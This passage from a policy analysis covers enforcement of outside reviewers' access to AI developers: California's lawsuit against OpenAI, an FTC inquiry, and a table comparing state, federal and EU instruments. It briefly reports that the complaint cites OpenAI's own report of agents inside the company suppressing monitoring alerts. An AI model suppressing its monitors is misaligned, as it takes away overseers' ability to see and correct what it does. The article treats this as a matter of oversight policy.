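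OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. Other developers also had incidents in 2026, and the complaint does use OpenAI's openness against it by citing the company's own report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

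A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it is dangerous to publish reports on safety failures or admit outside reviewers. Bonta could reply that a state can hardly ignore an attack on another company just because the attacker described it frankly. A law that required the same disclosures of every developer would reduce the problem, because a company's rivals could no longer protect themselves by keeping quiet.

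The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. None of the remedies described in news reports would give an outside reviewer access. A settlement could, if it included a monitor like the one Binance accepted. Evaluators who want such a monitor should tell the attorney general's office now which records they couldn't get, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

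### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can demand documents and written answers from companies and ask a court to enforce its demands. It normally keeps what it receives confidential, so outsiders may learn nothing from the inquiry for a long time.

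An FTC inquiry can end without any action, or in an order that lasts for decades. If the FTC imposed an order like the one against Twitter on an AI developer, a reviewer would have firmer access than under any of the 2026 agreements. But the FTC would first have to either persuade the developer to settle or show that it had probably broken the law.

### Who can enforce access

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Access for an outside reviewer | Sanction | Does it bind a new owner? |
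|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The reviewer | Whatever the parties wrote | Damages or a court order | Usually after a sale of shares; after a sale of assets, only if the buyer takes it over |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | None, unless the developer's framework promises it | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if the owner trains frontier models and is large enough |
| California SB 813 | State agency, against verifiers | None | A verifier can lose its designation | No developer has a duty under it |
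| California AB 1405, from 2029 | State agency, against auditors | None, but auditors must report gaps in access | An auditor can lose its registration | No, but auditors keep their evidence for ten years |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State attorney general | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, if the owner qualifies as a large developer |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | State attorney general | All materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, if the owner qualifies as a large developer |
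| EU AI Act | European Commission | Model and source code, for experts the Commission appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the owner provides the model in Europe |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, indirectly | Adequate access for outside evaluators | Closer scrutiny under the AI Act | Only if the owner signs |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Federal attorney general and states that opt in | Unredacted records at any time, for licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Yes, if the owner trains frontier models and is large enough |
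| White House accord | Nobody | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | None | Only morally, if at all |
| California's lawsuit | State attorney general | None so far; a settlement could add a monitor | Court-ordered changes, repayment and penalties | An order probably would, if the buyer took over the business knowing of it |
| FTC inquiry | FTC | None so far; an order could add an assessor | Depends on the outcome | An order could, as Twitter's did |
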